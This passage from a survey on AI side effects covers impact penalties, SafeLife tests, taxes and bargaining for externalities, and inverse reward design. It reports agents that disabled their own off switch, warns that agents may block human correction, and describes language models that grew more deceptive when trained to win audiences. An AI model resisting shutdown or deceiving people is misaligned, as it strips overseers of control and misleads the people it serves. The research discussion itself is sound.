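where ∅ is doing nothing, n is the number of auxiliary functions and λ is the weight. They hope that if the agent keeps its ability to pursue many arbitrary goals, it will usually keep its ability to pursue the true one.

Because the penalty uses an absolute value, it applies when the agent gains abilities as well as when it loses them. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in an environment where the agent could disable its own off switch. With the inaction baseline, agents penalised only for losses disabled the switch, while agents penalised for changes in either direction did not. But penalising gains also makes it harder for an agent to make improvements that people want.

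The *future-tasks* method, from the 2020 paper, assumes that side effects matter because people may later want something else done in the same place. The agent earns extra reward according to how quickly it could complete a randomly chosen next task, such as reaching a particular state. A task that would take it n steps contributes γⁿ. On its own, this reward again gives the agent a reason to interfere, since some future task might need the sushi. Krakovna and colleagues therefore add an imaginary second agent that has done nothing up to that point. A future task counts only when both agents have completed it, so it contributes γ^max(n, n′), where n′ is the number of steps the second agent needs. The real agent therefore gets no credit for preserving a task that would have become impossible if it had done nothing.

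They also formally define an incentive to interfere, which exists if, with the task reward set to zero, some policy would earn more of the extra reward than the default policy. They prove that the version with the second agent creates no such incentive in a deterministic world, where each action has only one possible outcome. In such a world, it also gives the agent the same incentives as relative reachability.

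### A box against the wall

Suppose a room is four squares wide and a box stands against the wall, in the second square from the left. The agent can push but not pull, so it can only slide the box along the wall. Once the box is in a corner (square 1 or 4), nobody can get behind it to push it out.

The agent has to move the box off square 2. It can push the box left into the corner, or walk round the box and push it right to square 3, from where the agent can push it back later. Here γ is 0.9, each push counts as one step, and the state of the world is the position of the box alone. The table gives the reachability of each square.

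| Box now in | To square 1 | To square 2 | To square 3 | To square 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square 2 (baseline) | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Square 3 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Square 1 (corner) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Moving the box to square 3 makes squares 1 and 2 slightly harder to reach, so the relative reachability penalty is (0.09 + 0.1)/4, or about 0.05. Pushing it into the corner gives a penalty of (1 + 0.9 + 0.81)/4, or about 0.68. With four auxiliary rewards, each giving 1 for getting the box to one of the squares, the attainable utility penalties are about 0.10 and 0.70. They are slightly higher because attainable utility also penalises gains. The future-tasks reward is about 0.90 if the box stays put, 0.86 if it moves to square 3 and 0.23 if it goes into the corner. Before rounding, the drops from the stay-put reward exactly equal the two relative reachability penalties.

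Now suppose the agent earns 50 points for finishing the task and loses one point per step. The route through the corner takes six steps and the other route takes eight. If the agent receives the penalty once, when it moves the box, the corner route is worth 44 − 0.68β and the other 42 − 0.05β. The agent uses the corner if β is below about 3.2 and slides the box to square 3 if β is between about 3.2 and about 880. If β is higher than that, it leaves the box alone and never finishes the task.

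Unreachability would also work here, with values of 0.1 and 1. It fails in the box test that Krakovna and colleagues used, where pushing the box the safe way leaves the agent on the far side of it. The agent cannot restore the exact starting arrangement after either push, so it receives the maximum penalty either way and takes the short route, pushing the box into the corner. Unreachability scored 0 with all three baselines, whereas relative reachability and attainable utility scored close to 1.

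The 2020 experiments by Krakovna and colleagues extended this to puzzles in which an agent collects coins and boxes are in the way. Collecting a coin is itself irreversible. In a puzzle with two boxes, an agent with no extra reward and an agent rewarded for being able to return to its starting state both stranded two boxes per attempt, while the future-tasks agent stranded none.

### SafeLife

These grids are small enough for a computer to work out nearly everything the agent could do. SafeLife, a test that Wainwright and Eckersley introduced in *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), is much larger, with billions of possible states. It is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid lives or dies at every step depending on how many of its neighbours are alive. The agent walks around the grid and earns points for tasks such as building patterns or removing red cells. The grid also contains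 green patterns that earn it nothing. The agent can wreck a green pattern just by walking past, because its presence stops neighbouring cells from changing.

Turner and colleagues tested attainable utility preservation in SafeLife with a single auxiliary reward. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress the agent's observations into one number, which became the auxiliary reward. The agent spent the next million steps learning how much of this reward it could collect from different situations. It then trained on the actual task for 3.9 million steps, while the weight λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1. The side-effect score measured how far the green cells ended up from where they would have been without the agent. The table compares these agents with agents trained by the same algorithm without the penalty.

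| Task | Reward compared with no penalty | Side effects as a share of those with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, fewer green cells | Higher | 28% |
| Build patterns, more green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 111% | 39% |
| Remove red cells | About the same | About 75% |

Turner and colleagues also tried a naive penalty on every cell that differed from its starting state. In tasks where little changed on its own, the agent protected the green cells about as well as or better than it did with attainable utility preservation, but earned less reward. Where new cells kept appearing, it wandered erratically and usually earned nothing. The starting-state baseline thus failed in a large, changing world as it had in the sushi restaurant, though with a different result.

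The size of the benefit is uncertain. In a separate set of runs on the first task in the table, the same settings removed just under half of the side effects instead of 72%. Turner and colleagues also tested most agents on the same eight levels used to train them. When they trained agents on more levels, side effects tended to increase, although even the worst settings did better than no penalty.

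Burden, Hernández-Orallo and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2021), in *Negative Side Effects and AI Agent Indicators*, asked whether agents become safer if they train for longer without any penalty. They trained agents with two standard algorithms, DQN and PPO, for 5, 10 and 30 million steps and tested each agent on 13,000 SafeLife levels of varying difficulty. They scored side effects from 0 (green cells untouched) to 1 (all green cells gone).

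| Agent | Levels passed | Average side-effect score |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 10% | 0.69 |
| DQN, 5 million steps | 4% | 0.23 |
| DQN, 10 million steps | 10% | 0.27 |
| DQN, 30 million steps | 30% | 0.25 |
| PPO, 5 million steps | 68% | 0.32 |
| PPO, 10 million steps | 68% | 0.24 |
| PPO, 30 million steps | 71% | 0.24 |

DQN passed seven times as many levels after the longest training as after the shortest, and did slightly more damage. PPO did less damage after 10 million steps than after 5 million, but further training brought no improvement. The safest agent also passed the fewest levels.

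PPO agents did little damage on levels where they earned almost no reward or almost all of it, and the most damage on levels in between. Burden and colleagues suggest this is because an agent in the middle range has only partly learned what to do. These results neither confirm nor contradict the prediction that stronger optimisation eventually uses up whatever the objective omits, because green cells earn no points and only sometimes block the agent's way, so a stronger agent gains little by destroying more of them.

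Both SafeLife studies are now dated. One of Turner and colleagues' training runs took about eight hours on a single graphics processor, and the agents only played SafeLife. The studies show that a penalty can work in a large environment, but they do not show how well it would restrain today's language-model agents.

### Choosing the weight

In the box example, any weight from about 4 to 880 works, but in other cases no weight does. Suppose an agent can earn two points through a change that people want and three through a needless one, and both changes have the same measured impact d. Allowing the useful change requires βd to be less than 2, while preventing the needless one requires it to be more than 3.

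Even when a good weight exists, designers may not be able to recognise it. In their 2018 experiments, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight weights and kept the one that performed best on the designers' true preferences, which the agent could not see. This is a fair way to compare penalties in a laboratory, but a designer who could measure true preferences would have little need for a penalty. In 2020 they instead chose the largest weight that still let the agent complete its task, which requires no knowledge of the harm. In SafeLife, raising the maximum weight from 0.1 to 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and at higher weights it stopped moving.

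Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust the weight while the agent is in use. They replace attainable utilities with scores that other models give to each possible action, and penalise actions whose scores differ from those of a cautious default. After each step, the weight rises if the observed harm exceeded a chosen target and falls otherwise. They prove that the long-run average harm stays at or below the target if the default action is harmless and a large enough weight always makes the agent choose it.

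Overman and Bayati tried the method on a text adventure game in which players can gain by lying, stealing or hurting others. A language model playing without the penalty committed violations at a rate of 21.5% and earned an average reward of 54.0. With a target rate of 15%, the violation rate fell to 12.7% and the reward was about the same, at 55.5. With a target of 5%, the violation rate was 6.2%, but the reward fell to 39.5. To apply the method, they used another instance of the same model to count the violations in every available action, and took the action with the fewest as the default. The method thus solves the problem of setting the penalty's weight by relying on a measure of harm, which impact penalties were supposed to make unnecessary.

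*RLVP* (2026) also depends on specifying the harm. It trains language-model agents with a penalty for breaking stated rules, such as a rule against repeating a request that someone has just refused. On one benchmark, this cut harmful actions about sixfold without making the agent less active, but the small model tested rarely completed the tasks with or without the penalty.

### What the agent has to represent

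A penalty can count only changes recorded in the agent's description of the world. The calculation for the box used only the box's position, so a deep scratch in the floor would not have increased the penalty.

The penalty also depends on how a description divides the world into states. Suppose a room contains a vase that is either whole or broken and a chair that can stand in any of a hundred places, giving 200 possible arrangements. Breaking the vase puts half of them out of reach, so the relative reachability penalty without discounting is 0.5. Wedging the chair permanently behind a radiator puts 198 out of reach, for a penalty of 0.99, even though most people would rather keep the vase. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others and learning the weights from human feedback, but then people again have to tell the agent what matters.

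Calculating the penalty exactly is also impractical outside small grids, because relative reachability compares every pair of states. In the 2020 experiments, the exact future-tasks method ran out of memory on a puzzle with three boxes and three coins. An agent that used a neural network to estimate the same quantity still stranded about one box per attempt, compared with three for an agent with no extra reward. In SafeLife, agents with the one-number auxiliary reward earned less as the number of training levels grew. Turner and colleagues suspect that a single number could not capture so many different levels. This is a particular concern under distributional shift, because the agent may judge its impact least accurately in surroundings absent from its training.

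### Whose options the penalty protects

Reachability and attainable utility both measure what the agent can still do. This often matches what other people can still do, because a broken vase is broken for everyone, but the two can differ. A delivery robot that parks across a wheelchair ramp for an hour can drive away at any time, so it loses almost no options and incurs almost no penalty, while a person in a wheelchair cannot get into the building. Similarly, the car that soaks people on the pavement can still go wherever it could before. Burden and colleagues point out that a penalty on irreversible effects may let an agent repeat reversible ones indefinitely.

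An impact penalty therefore protects third parties best against lasting damage to things the agent might also use, and poorly against delay, nuisance or the loss of something only they need. A reward that included other agents' welfare would address those harms more directly. An agent that values its own options may also defend those options against people, as the agents that disabled their off switch did.

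### When the true objective arrives late

An agent still has good reason to keep its options open, because its designers may correct its objective later. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, model this as a *delayed specification game*. The agent starts with only a probability distribution over possible objectives. At some later step a human reveals the true one, and the agent then pursues it as well as it can, so the question is how the agent should act before that step.

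They prove that the best policy balances the expected reward before the correction against the agent's average ability to pursue the possible objectives afterwards. If the correction has the same probability p of arriving at each step, the agent should act as if its reward in state s were

(1 − p) · E[R(s)] + p · E[V\*(s)],

where E is the average over possible objectives, R(s) is the immediate reward under one of them, and V\*(s) is the most reward the agent could collect from s onwards under that objective. The agent should also discount the future more heavily, multiplying its discount factor by 1 − p.

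The same result can be written as an impact penalty with weight p/(1 − p). In this model, the weight reflects how soon the designer expects to correct the agent. A designer who expects to do so after about ten steps would set p to 0.1, which gives a weight of about 0.11.

The model is less useful for choosing a baseline. The penalty form compares the agent's position with the position it would have been in had it done nothing. The agent's choices do not affect this baseline position, so including it does not change the best policy. The earlier future-tasks agent took the sushi because it was rewarded for options without filtering them through a baseline. Turner and colleagues concede that the choice of baseline "remains more of an art than a science".

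Turner and colleagues tested the idea in two small grids, comparing agents that used attainable utility preservation with agents that only maximised the task reward. Each agent acted for ten steps before learning its true objective. In a grid with a box that could get stuck in a corner, the penalised agent did better on 780 of 1,000 random objectives. In a grid where the agent could bump into a person walking back and forth, it did better on only 493, and the median difference was almost zero. They are not sure why the results differ. Bumping into someone may close off fewer of the agent's own options than jamming a box in a corner, which would fit the objection about whose options the penalty protects.

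The penalised agents did far better than the plain ones in both grids when the true objective punished the side effect, though Turner and colleagues point out that attainable utility preservation was designed to pass these tests. More surprisingly, the penalised agents did only slightly worse when the true objective was the exact opposite and rewarded the side effect, because they had kept both outcomes possible.

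The reply depends on the correction arriving. In the model, nothing the agent does affects when it arrives. Turner and colleagues warn that a real agent sharing an environment with people might prevent them from correcting it, or move too far away for them to reach it easily. They also note that knowing what trade-off an agent should make is different from knowing how to train an agent to make it.

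For third parties, the result also depends on which objectives the designer considers possible. The formula includes harm done before the correction only through the average reward E[R(s)]. If none of the possible objectives gives weight to people on the pavement, a car that keeps all its options open will still drive through the puddles and splash them.

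## Making the agent bear the costs it puts on others

The car on the wet road would slow down for puddles if soaking people were as bad for the car as it is for them. Economists have two main ways of making a decision-maker bear the costs it puts on others. Pigou's tax adds the cost of the harm to the price of the activity. The other, which goes back to Coase, is to let those who cause the harm bargain with those who suffer it. *The Coase Theorem and Ideal Exchanges* (2025) recounts that the conventional view before Coase was that the state could correct externalities with taxes and subsidies, and that Coase drew attention to what private negotiation could achieve.

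### A tax and a bargain

Suppose a software agent schedules a firm's delivery drones, which fly over a village for q hours a day. The next hour is worth 10 − q to the firm, so the first is worth nearly 10 and the tenth almost nothing. The firm gains 10q − q²/2 from q hours of flying. Each hour of noise costs the villagers 4.

An agent that ignores the villagers schedules 10 hours. The firm gains 50 and the villagers lose 40, so total welfare is 10. If the firm has to pay a tax of 4 per hour and the agent counts this as a cost, it stops at 6 hours, because another hour would gain the firm less than the tax. The firm now gains 42 before tax and the villagers lose 24, so total welfare is 18, the highest possible. The tax payment itself does not affect the total because it only moves money from the firm to the state. The villagers still lose 24 from the noise unless the state passes the money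 on to them.

Bargaining can lead to the same schedule. If the villagers have a right to silence, the firm can buy six hours from them for any price between 24 and 42, and both sides gain. If the firm has a right to fly, the villagers can pay it to stop after six hours, at any price between the 8 it would give up and the 16 of noise they would avoid. The drones fly for six hours either way, a result that *Applications of the Coase Theorem* (2020) calls the invariance thesis. But compared with having no drones, the villagers end up no worse off and up to 18 better off if they have a right to silence, and at least 32 worse off if they don't.

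The Coase theorem holds only under strong conditions. *Learning to Mitigate Externalities* (Scheid, Capitaine and colleagues, 2024) lists clear property rights, low negotiating costs, and parties who know their own payoffs and each other's. *Applications of the Coase Theorem* adds that people must behave the same whether or not they hold the right. A villager who would pay 20 for a quiet morning but demand 100 to give one up violates this condition. Abildtrup, Jensen and Dubgaard, whom Scheid and colleagues cite, found that the theorem failed in Denmark, where waterworks could pay farmers to pollute less. Strategic behaviour and unequal information were important reasons.

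With a tax, the villagers don't have to organise or negotiate, but the state has to know how much harm an hour of flying does and how many hours the drones fly.

### When the price is out of date

Suppose the developers trained the agent with a charge of 4 per hour, which was right for the village, and the firm then uses it next to a hospital, where each hour of noise causes harm of 9. The agent still schedules six hours. The firm gains 42, the patients lose 54, and total welfare is −12. The best schedule would have been one hour, with a total welfare of 0.5.

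If t is the charge and h the true harm per hour, both between 0 and 10, total welfare is

(10 − h)²/2 − (t − h)²/2.

The first term is the best possible result, and the second is the loss from a wrong price. The loss grows with the square of the error, so a slightly wrong price does little damage. *POTs* (Kulynych, Troncoso and colleagues, 2018) finds a similar pattern in a more general model, where a company chooses its system's settings using an estimate of the benefit to society. For a class of strictly concave utility functions, the harm from a small error in that estimate grows roughly with the square of the error.

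| True harm per hour | Charge per hour | Hours flown | Total welfare | Best possible welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 18 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 18 | 18 |
| 9 | 0 | 10 | −40 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 4 | 6 | −12 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 40 | 40.5 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 36 | 40.5 |

At the hospital, the old charge is still much better than none. Over a warehouse district where an hour of flying does only 1 unit of harm, it is worse than none, because the agent gives up useful flights to avoid a small nuisance. In this example, a charge is better than none as long as it is less than twice the true harm.

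Bargaining works better after such a change if the people affected can reopen the deal. Patients who can't sleep know that the noise has become a problem before any tax authority measures it. But if the firm negotiated only with the village and then moved its drones near the hospital, the patients have no deal to reopen, and the firm owes the hospital nothing under its contract with the village.

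### Putting other people's returns into the reward

A developer can also build the cost directly into the agent's reward. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, do this by estimating how well others will fare in the world the agent leaves behind. In their basic version the agent finishes its task before anyone else acts. At each step it receives α₁ times its ordinary task reward, and at the last step, when it leaves the world in state s′, it also receives

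γ · α₂ · Σ P(V) · V(s′).

Each function V is a guess at the total reward another agent can expect from s′ onwards. P(V) is the probability that the guess is right, the sum covers all the guesses, and γ is the discount factor. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues call the weights α₁ and α₂ *caring coefficients*. If both are 1, a loss to others counts as much as an equal loss to the agent, as it would under a tax equal to the full harm.

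In another version, everyone acts at the same time and the agent receives a share of the others' rewards as they occur. An impact penalty barely affects the delivery robot parked across a wheelchair ramp, but in this version the robot would lose reward for every minute that somebody waits at the bottom.

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues tested this version in a small grid world where two agents each have to build a box. Both need to enter a factory, but there is only one key. The second agent follows a fixed script, while the first learns with α₁ set to 1 and different values of α₂. Rewards are negative because each step carries a penalty.

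| Weight on the second agent (α₂) | What the first agent does | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/90 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Between 1/90 and 1 | Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | Lets the second agent use the key first | −33 | −25 | −58 |

The first agent loses 1 by returning the key and spares the second a loss of 90, so it will return the key if it gives the second agent's losses any weight above 1/90. Such a small weight works here only because the harm is so much larger than the loss from avoiding it. With the drones, a weight of 1/90 on the villagers' losses would shorten a ten-hour schedule by less than three minutes.

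Too large a weight causes different problems. In another of their examples, an agent gives a weight of 10 to the owner of a garden, who loses 20 whenever someone walks through it. The agent builds a fence at a cost of 50, and the fence also forces a third agent to take a longer route.

The basic version can also give the agent a reason never to finish, because the penalty for its effect on others comes only at the end. More seriously, Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that they don't address how to obtain realistic guesses about what other people value. An agent that learned those guesses in the village would use them to judge its effects on people in the hospital.

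### Agents that make contracts

In *Get It in Writing*, Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022) let a learning agent propose a contract that moves reward between the agents depending on what they do. Any other agent can veto it. If they all accept, each agent can still take any action, but the contract changes the reward for each action.

They illustrate this with the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Both lose 1 if they cooperate and 2 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector loses nothing and the other player loses 3. Defecting is better whatever the other player does, so selfish players both lose 2. If they sign a contract under which a defector pays the other player 1.5, a lone defector loses 1.5, and so does the player who cooperated. Cooperating is then better whatever the other player does, so signing reduces each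 player's loss from 2 to 1.

Christoffersen and colleagues prove that this works in general if the agents can observe everything that happens and choose from a wide enough range of contracts. Every *subgame-perfect equilibrium*, a set of strategies that no agent would gain by abandoning at any point in the game, then has the highest possible total reward. The proposer can offer the others exactly what they would get without a contract and take the whole gain for itself, so it does best by making the total as large as it can. The guarantee can fail if more than one agent can propose contracts.

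Christoffersen and colleagues ran experiments with two, four and eight agents, including one in which cars block an ambulance on a road. The ambulance loses 100 in reward for every step it is delayed, while each car loses only 1, so selfish cars don't let it through. The ambulance can offer a contract that pays cars for staying behind it and charges those ahead. Total reward was much higher with contracts than when the agents trained separately. But the ambulance may have to pay the cars for its right of way, just as a village without a right to silence has to pay the drone firm. The researchers wrote the form of each contract by hand, so they already knew which harm it had to address.

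Scheid and colleagues relax the assumption that the parties know their payoffs. In their main example, an upstream firm's pollution reduces a downstream firm's profits. They prove that without payments between the firms, if the upstream firm learns what is best for itself and this differs from what is best for the two firms together, the total lost welfare grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

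If payments are allowed, the downstream firm can learn to bargain. It first searches for the smallest payment that makes the upstream firm choose each action, roughly halving the range of possible payments after each batch of offers. It then uses a standard learning algorithm to learn which action is worth paying for. Scheid and colleagues prove that the average loss per round then shrinks towards zero, although the downstream firm never learns faster than the upstream one. The downstream firm therefore bears the harm while both firms learn, and afterwards pays the upstream firm to act better.

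In a simulation with ten possible actions and five million rounds, the firms settled on the best joint outcome. The upstream firm's own best level of activity was 5 and the best joint level was 8, so the downstream firm was paying it to do more. The simulation supports the bargaining method but does not show a polluter cutting back.

### Why no list of harms is complete

A tax or a contract covers only the harms that somebody has written into it. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) call misspecified rewards "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", and argue that rewards leave things out for much the same reasons that contracts do. An agreement to deliver a hundred pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 leaves unstated that the parties don't expect delivery if a hurricane has wiped out the crop, or payment if the peas are rotten. As Zhuang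 and Hadfield-Menell noted, people drafting a contract overlook things and want to save effort. They also leave out terms that no court could check, just as designers leave out goals that no known technique can teach an agent.

Charging an agent for the harms that are easy to measure can make its other harms worse. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw on work by the economists Holmström and Milgrom, who explain why a school might pay teachers a fixed salary instead of rewarding test scores. If pay depended on scores, teachers would spend more time on test practice and less on creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure. Similarly, if the state taxes drone noise over houses, the agent may send the drones over a nature reserve where nobody measures noise. The best charge on the measurable harm may then be lower than the harm itself.

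They also suggest giving the agent a stake in the whole enterprise, which they compare to selling it the firm. They mention a Google system that labelled photographs of Black people as gorillas. Under a reward for correct labels, this is one error among many, whereas a reward that also covered bad publicity and lost users would have penalised it heavily. But a stake in the company only makes the agent bear harms that eventually reach the company. If the victims have no influence over its revenue or reputation, the agent still has no reason to protect them.

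Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also argue that a human worker walks round a vase the contract never mentions because the worker knows the contract has implied terms, which courts, employers and other people enforce through damages, dismissal or disapproval. They think a robust solution for AI will similarly need an agent that can consult the norms around it when its instructions don't cover a situation. They don't propose programming in a fixed set of norms, because whether it is acceptable to break the vase depends on the circumstances. If the boxes hold medical equipment that injured patients need urgently, for example, nobody may care about the vase.

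### Models trained to win over an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what happens when developers train language models to win customers, votes or attention without penalising deception. They used two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They explicitly instructed the models to stay truthful while writing sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles.

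For each of 1,024 training items per task, a model wrote competing messages. Twenty simulated people, played by GPT-4o mini with different biographies, each chose a favourite. El and Zou then trained the model on the majority's choice. In a second method, text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. Afterwards, GPT-4o checked messages about 1,024 new items for deception and other harms. The table shows the results for text feedback.

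| Task | Model | Choices won against the untrained model | Deceptive messages before training | Deceptive messages after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

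In one case the trained model advertised a watch case as soft silicone, although the product description didn't mention silicone. El and Zou also found that both models produced more populist rhetoric in campaign statements and encouraged harmful behaviour more in social media posts after training. Deception fell only in Llama's social media posts. This fits the earlier point that a quantity omitted from the objective gets worse only when it competes with the objective, though El and Zou don't establish why deception fell there.

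Some of the headline figures in the abstract are misleading. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the sales figure comes from the simpler training method and the deception figure from text feedback. The percentages also make small changes sound large, since the 14.0% rise is from 2.3 to 2.6 deceptive pitches per hundred.

The gain in persuasion carried over to real people. El and Zou showed human participants pairs of product descriptions, and the participants preferred the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%). The rise in deception was less consistent. On average, misleading sales claims and populism still increased with a second simulated audience, described by age, income and similar facts instead of biographies, but election disinformation did not change and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly.

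The simulated customers also never receive the watch case. A real buyer who finds that it isn't silicone can return it or leave a bad review, which puts part of the cost back on the seller. El and Zou recognise that real users might penalise fabrication in this way, which would reduce the problem. That would protect customers better than voters, who can't take back their votes and whose choice also affects people who recognised the claim as false.

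Training could penalise the agent for each message that a checking model flags. El and Zou suggest using such checks to suppress harmful behaviour, but they warn that no set of individual checks can cover everything. When they compared GPT-4o's judgements with human labels on a small sample, GPT-4o missed four of the ten messages that people had labelled as encouraging harm. A penalty based on that check would not have applied to those four messages.

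### Who sets the price, and for whom

The company that runs an agent is often the one that estimates its harms. Kulynych and colleagues explain why even a well-meaning company may do this badly. It may misjudge what its users need, and it may know nothing about people who don't use its product. A home-rental site could treat all its guests fairly and still disrupt the housing market for their neighbours. Even a company with full information might not be able to afford to act on it. Other companies don't want to count the harm, because they profit from making others bear it.

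Even with perfect measurements, someone has to decide how to combine them. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues show this with an agent that plays with a doll and then has to leave it somewhere for the others. If it maximises the average of their returns, it leaves the doll close to most of them. If it maximises the return of whoever is worst off, it chooses the spot that minimises the longest walk. If it only avoids making anyone worse off than at the start, it leaves the doll where it was, because moving it would harm one of them. The agent considers the others under all three rules, and we can't determine which rule is right by measuring distances. Losses may also be hard to compare, since one agent's rewards may run into the hundreds while another's stay below ten.

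The outcome of bargaining depends on what people can pay. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that markets give little weight to people who have little to begin with. Without a right to silence, a poor village would buy less of it than a rich one, even if the noise disturbed both equally.

Bargaining also becomes impractical with many victims. If each of the million advertising messages in the earlier example takes one cent's worth of attention from its recipient, the total harm is $10,000, but no recipient would spend even a minute negotiating over a cent. If they had to pay the sender to stop, each would prefer to let the others pay. A tax suits this case better because one authority can add up the losses. It can also tax harm to people nobody has identified, if it can estimate how many there are and how much they lose. The formal results on bargaining are little help here, because Scheid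 and colleagues' theorem covers two players and everyone in Christoffersen and colleagues' games can sign the contract.

### Countermeasures by the people affected

When a system doesn't account for the harm it causes, the people affected can sometimes make it do so. Kulynych and colleagues use the term *Protective Optimization Technologies* for tools that let people counter a system's harms from outside, without the provider's cooperation. These tools often work by changing the information the system receives. *Questioning the assumptions behind fairness solutions* (2018) describes residents whose streets filled with drivers following Waze, a navigation app that uses reports from its users. The residents reported road closures and heavy traffic on their own streets so that the app would send drivers elsewhere. Uber drivers have responded to low pay by turning their apps off and on again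 to trigger higher prices.

The town of Leonia in New Jersey, next to a bridge into New York City, had the same problem with Waze. It briefly closed its streets to outsiders, which turned out to be illegal. As an alternative, Kulynych and colleagues modelled the town as a network of 251 junctions and 661 stretches of road. They used a computer to search for the cheapest set of streets to slow down, for example with speed bumps or lower limits, so that no route through town would be quicker than the motorway. Waze's objective includes travel time but not the residents' peace and quiet, so slowing the streets makes the app less likely to send drivers through town.

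On their estimates, if Leonia changes nothing, Waze starts sending drivers through the town when motorway traffic slows to about 31 miles per hour. If the town can add up to 25% to the travel time on each street, this doesn't happen until motorway traffic slows to 26 miles per hour. With up to 75%, the threshold falls to 19. In Lieusaint, a larger town in France, adding up to 75% lowers the threshold from 16 miles per hour to below 10.

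These figures come from map data and assume that Waze always picks the quickest route, since Kulynych and colleagues don't know its actual algorithm. The solution also makes the residents' own trips longer, and some drivers may go through the next town instead. Kulynych and colleagues accept that such tools sometimes only shift the harm. The tools also depend on people knowing which system is responsible and being able to change something it measures. Leonia's residents knew about Waze and the town controlled its streets, but the pedestrian soaked by a passing car may have neither advantage.

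## When deployment contains what training did not

Noise taxes and speed bumps address harms that people have already noticed, but an agent in a new setting can also cause harm that nobody noticed during training because it could not happen there. Sometimes the objective omits something that was absent from training, so the agent has no reason to avoid harming it. In other cases the objective is correct, but the agent has learned a different goal that earned just as much reward in training.

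### Lava that the designer never imagined

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, who builds a robot to travel to a pot of gold. She expects it to encounter only grass and dirt, so she rewards it for arriving quickly and staying off the grass. When the robot comes to a patch of lava, it drives in because Alice's reward includes no penalty for lava, and the lava destroys it.

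Suppose the robot loses one point for each dirt square it crosses. Route A crosses one dirt square and two lava squares, while route B crosses seven dirt squares.

| Points lost per lava square | Value of route A | Value of route B | Better route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Alice's stated reward) | −1 | −7 | A |
| 3 | −7 | −7 | Either |
| 10 | −21 | −7 | B |

A robot that takes Alice's reward literally chooses A. If it considers that the true penalty for lava might be 10 points and plans for the worst case, A scores −21 and B scores −7, so it chooses B.

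*Inverse reward design* is a method for working out which other rewards the robot should consider. The robot treats the stated reward as evidence about what the designer wants, and takes into account the setting she wrote it for. Let φ count how many squares of each type a route crosses, and let w be the points for each type, so that the route's value is w·φ. Alice states the weights w̃, but her true weights are w\*. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that she is more likely to state a reward if it leads to behaviour she truly likes on the training map:

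P(w̃ | w\*) ∝ exp(β w\*·φ̃).

Here φ̃ is the average count of each type of square when the robot follows w̃ on the training map, and β measures how good Alice is at designing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true reward:

P(w\* | w̃) ∝ P(w\*) · exp(β w\*·φ̃) / Z(w\*),

where Z adds up the same exponential over all the rewards Alice could have stated.

The training map has no lava, so the lava count is zero whichever reward Alice states. The weight on lava therefore drops out of both the exponential and Z, and the robot learns nothing about lava from her reward. It does learn about grass, because Alice would have been unlikely to choose a reward that kept the robot off grass if she liked it.

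The robot then draws a sample of possible true rewards and looks for a route that does well under the worst of them. Planning for the average would not be cautious enough. If the robot thinks lava carries a 10-point penalty with probability p and no penalty otherwise, route A has an expected value of −1 − 20p. This is better than −7 as long as p is below 0.3, so the robot would still drive into the lava if it saw a one-in-four chance of heavy damage.

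Worst-case planning requires further choices, several of which *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) also lists. The robot can use a single worst reward for the whole route or a separate one at each step. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the separate version much more reliable, probably because the single version needs one reward in a small sample to be harsh on every dangerous terrain. The robot also needs a reference point. If it gives its starting position the same value under every possible reward, it tends to stay put when it is very unsure. In these experiments the robot did best when it compared each route with its typical behaviour in training, though this may only be because the test maps closely resembled the training map.

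### Testing the cautious robot

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on small simulated maps. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. They measured how often the robot entered a lava square.

In the easiest version, the robot could recognise lava, but its stated reward gave no reliable guidance about it. The robot that used inverse reward design entered lava less often than the one that took the reward literally. In another version, the robot had two sensors that always agreed in training. On the test maps, lava looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other. The literal robot relied on one sensor and sometimes headed for the lava, while the robot that used inverse reward design preferred a target that both sensors recognised.

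In the harder versions, the robot had no sensor for lava. It saw 50 numbers for each square, which varied with the type of terrain. When the designer fitted the reward directly to these numbers, using 1,000 examples of familiar terrain, the method worked about as well as before. It did much worse when the designer first trained a classifier to label every square as dirt, grass or target and then attached rewards to the labels. The classifier had no label for lava, so it had a good chance of labelling at least one lava square as a target. The robot then lost most of the evidence that the square was unusual.

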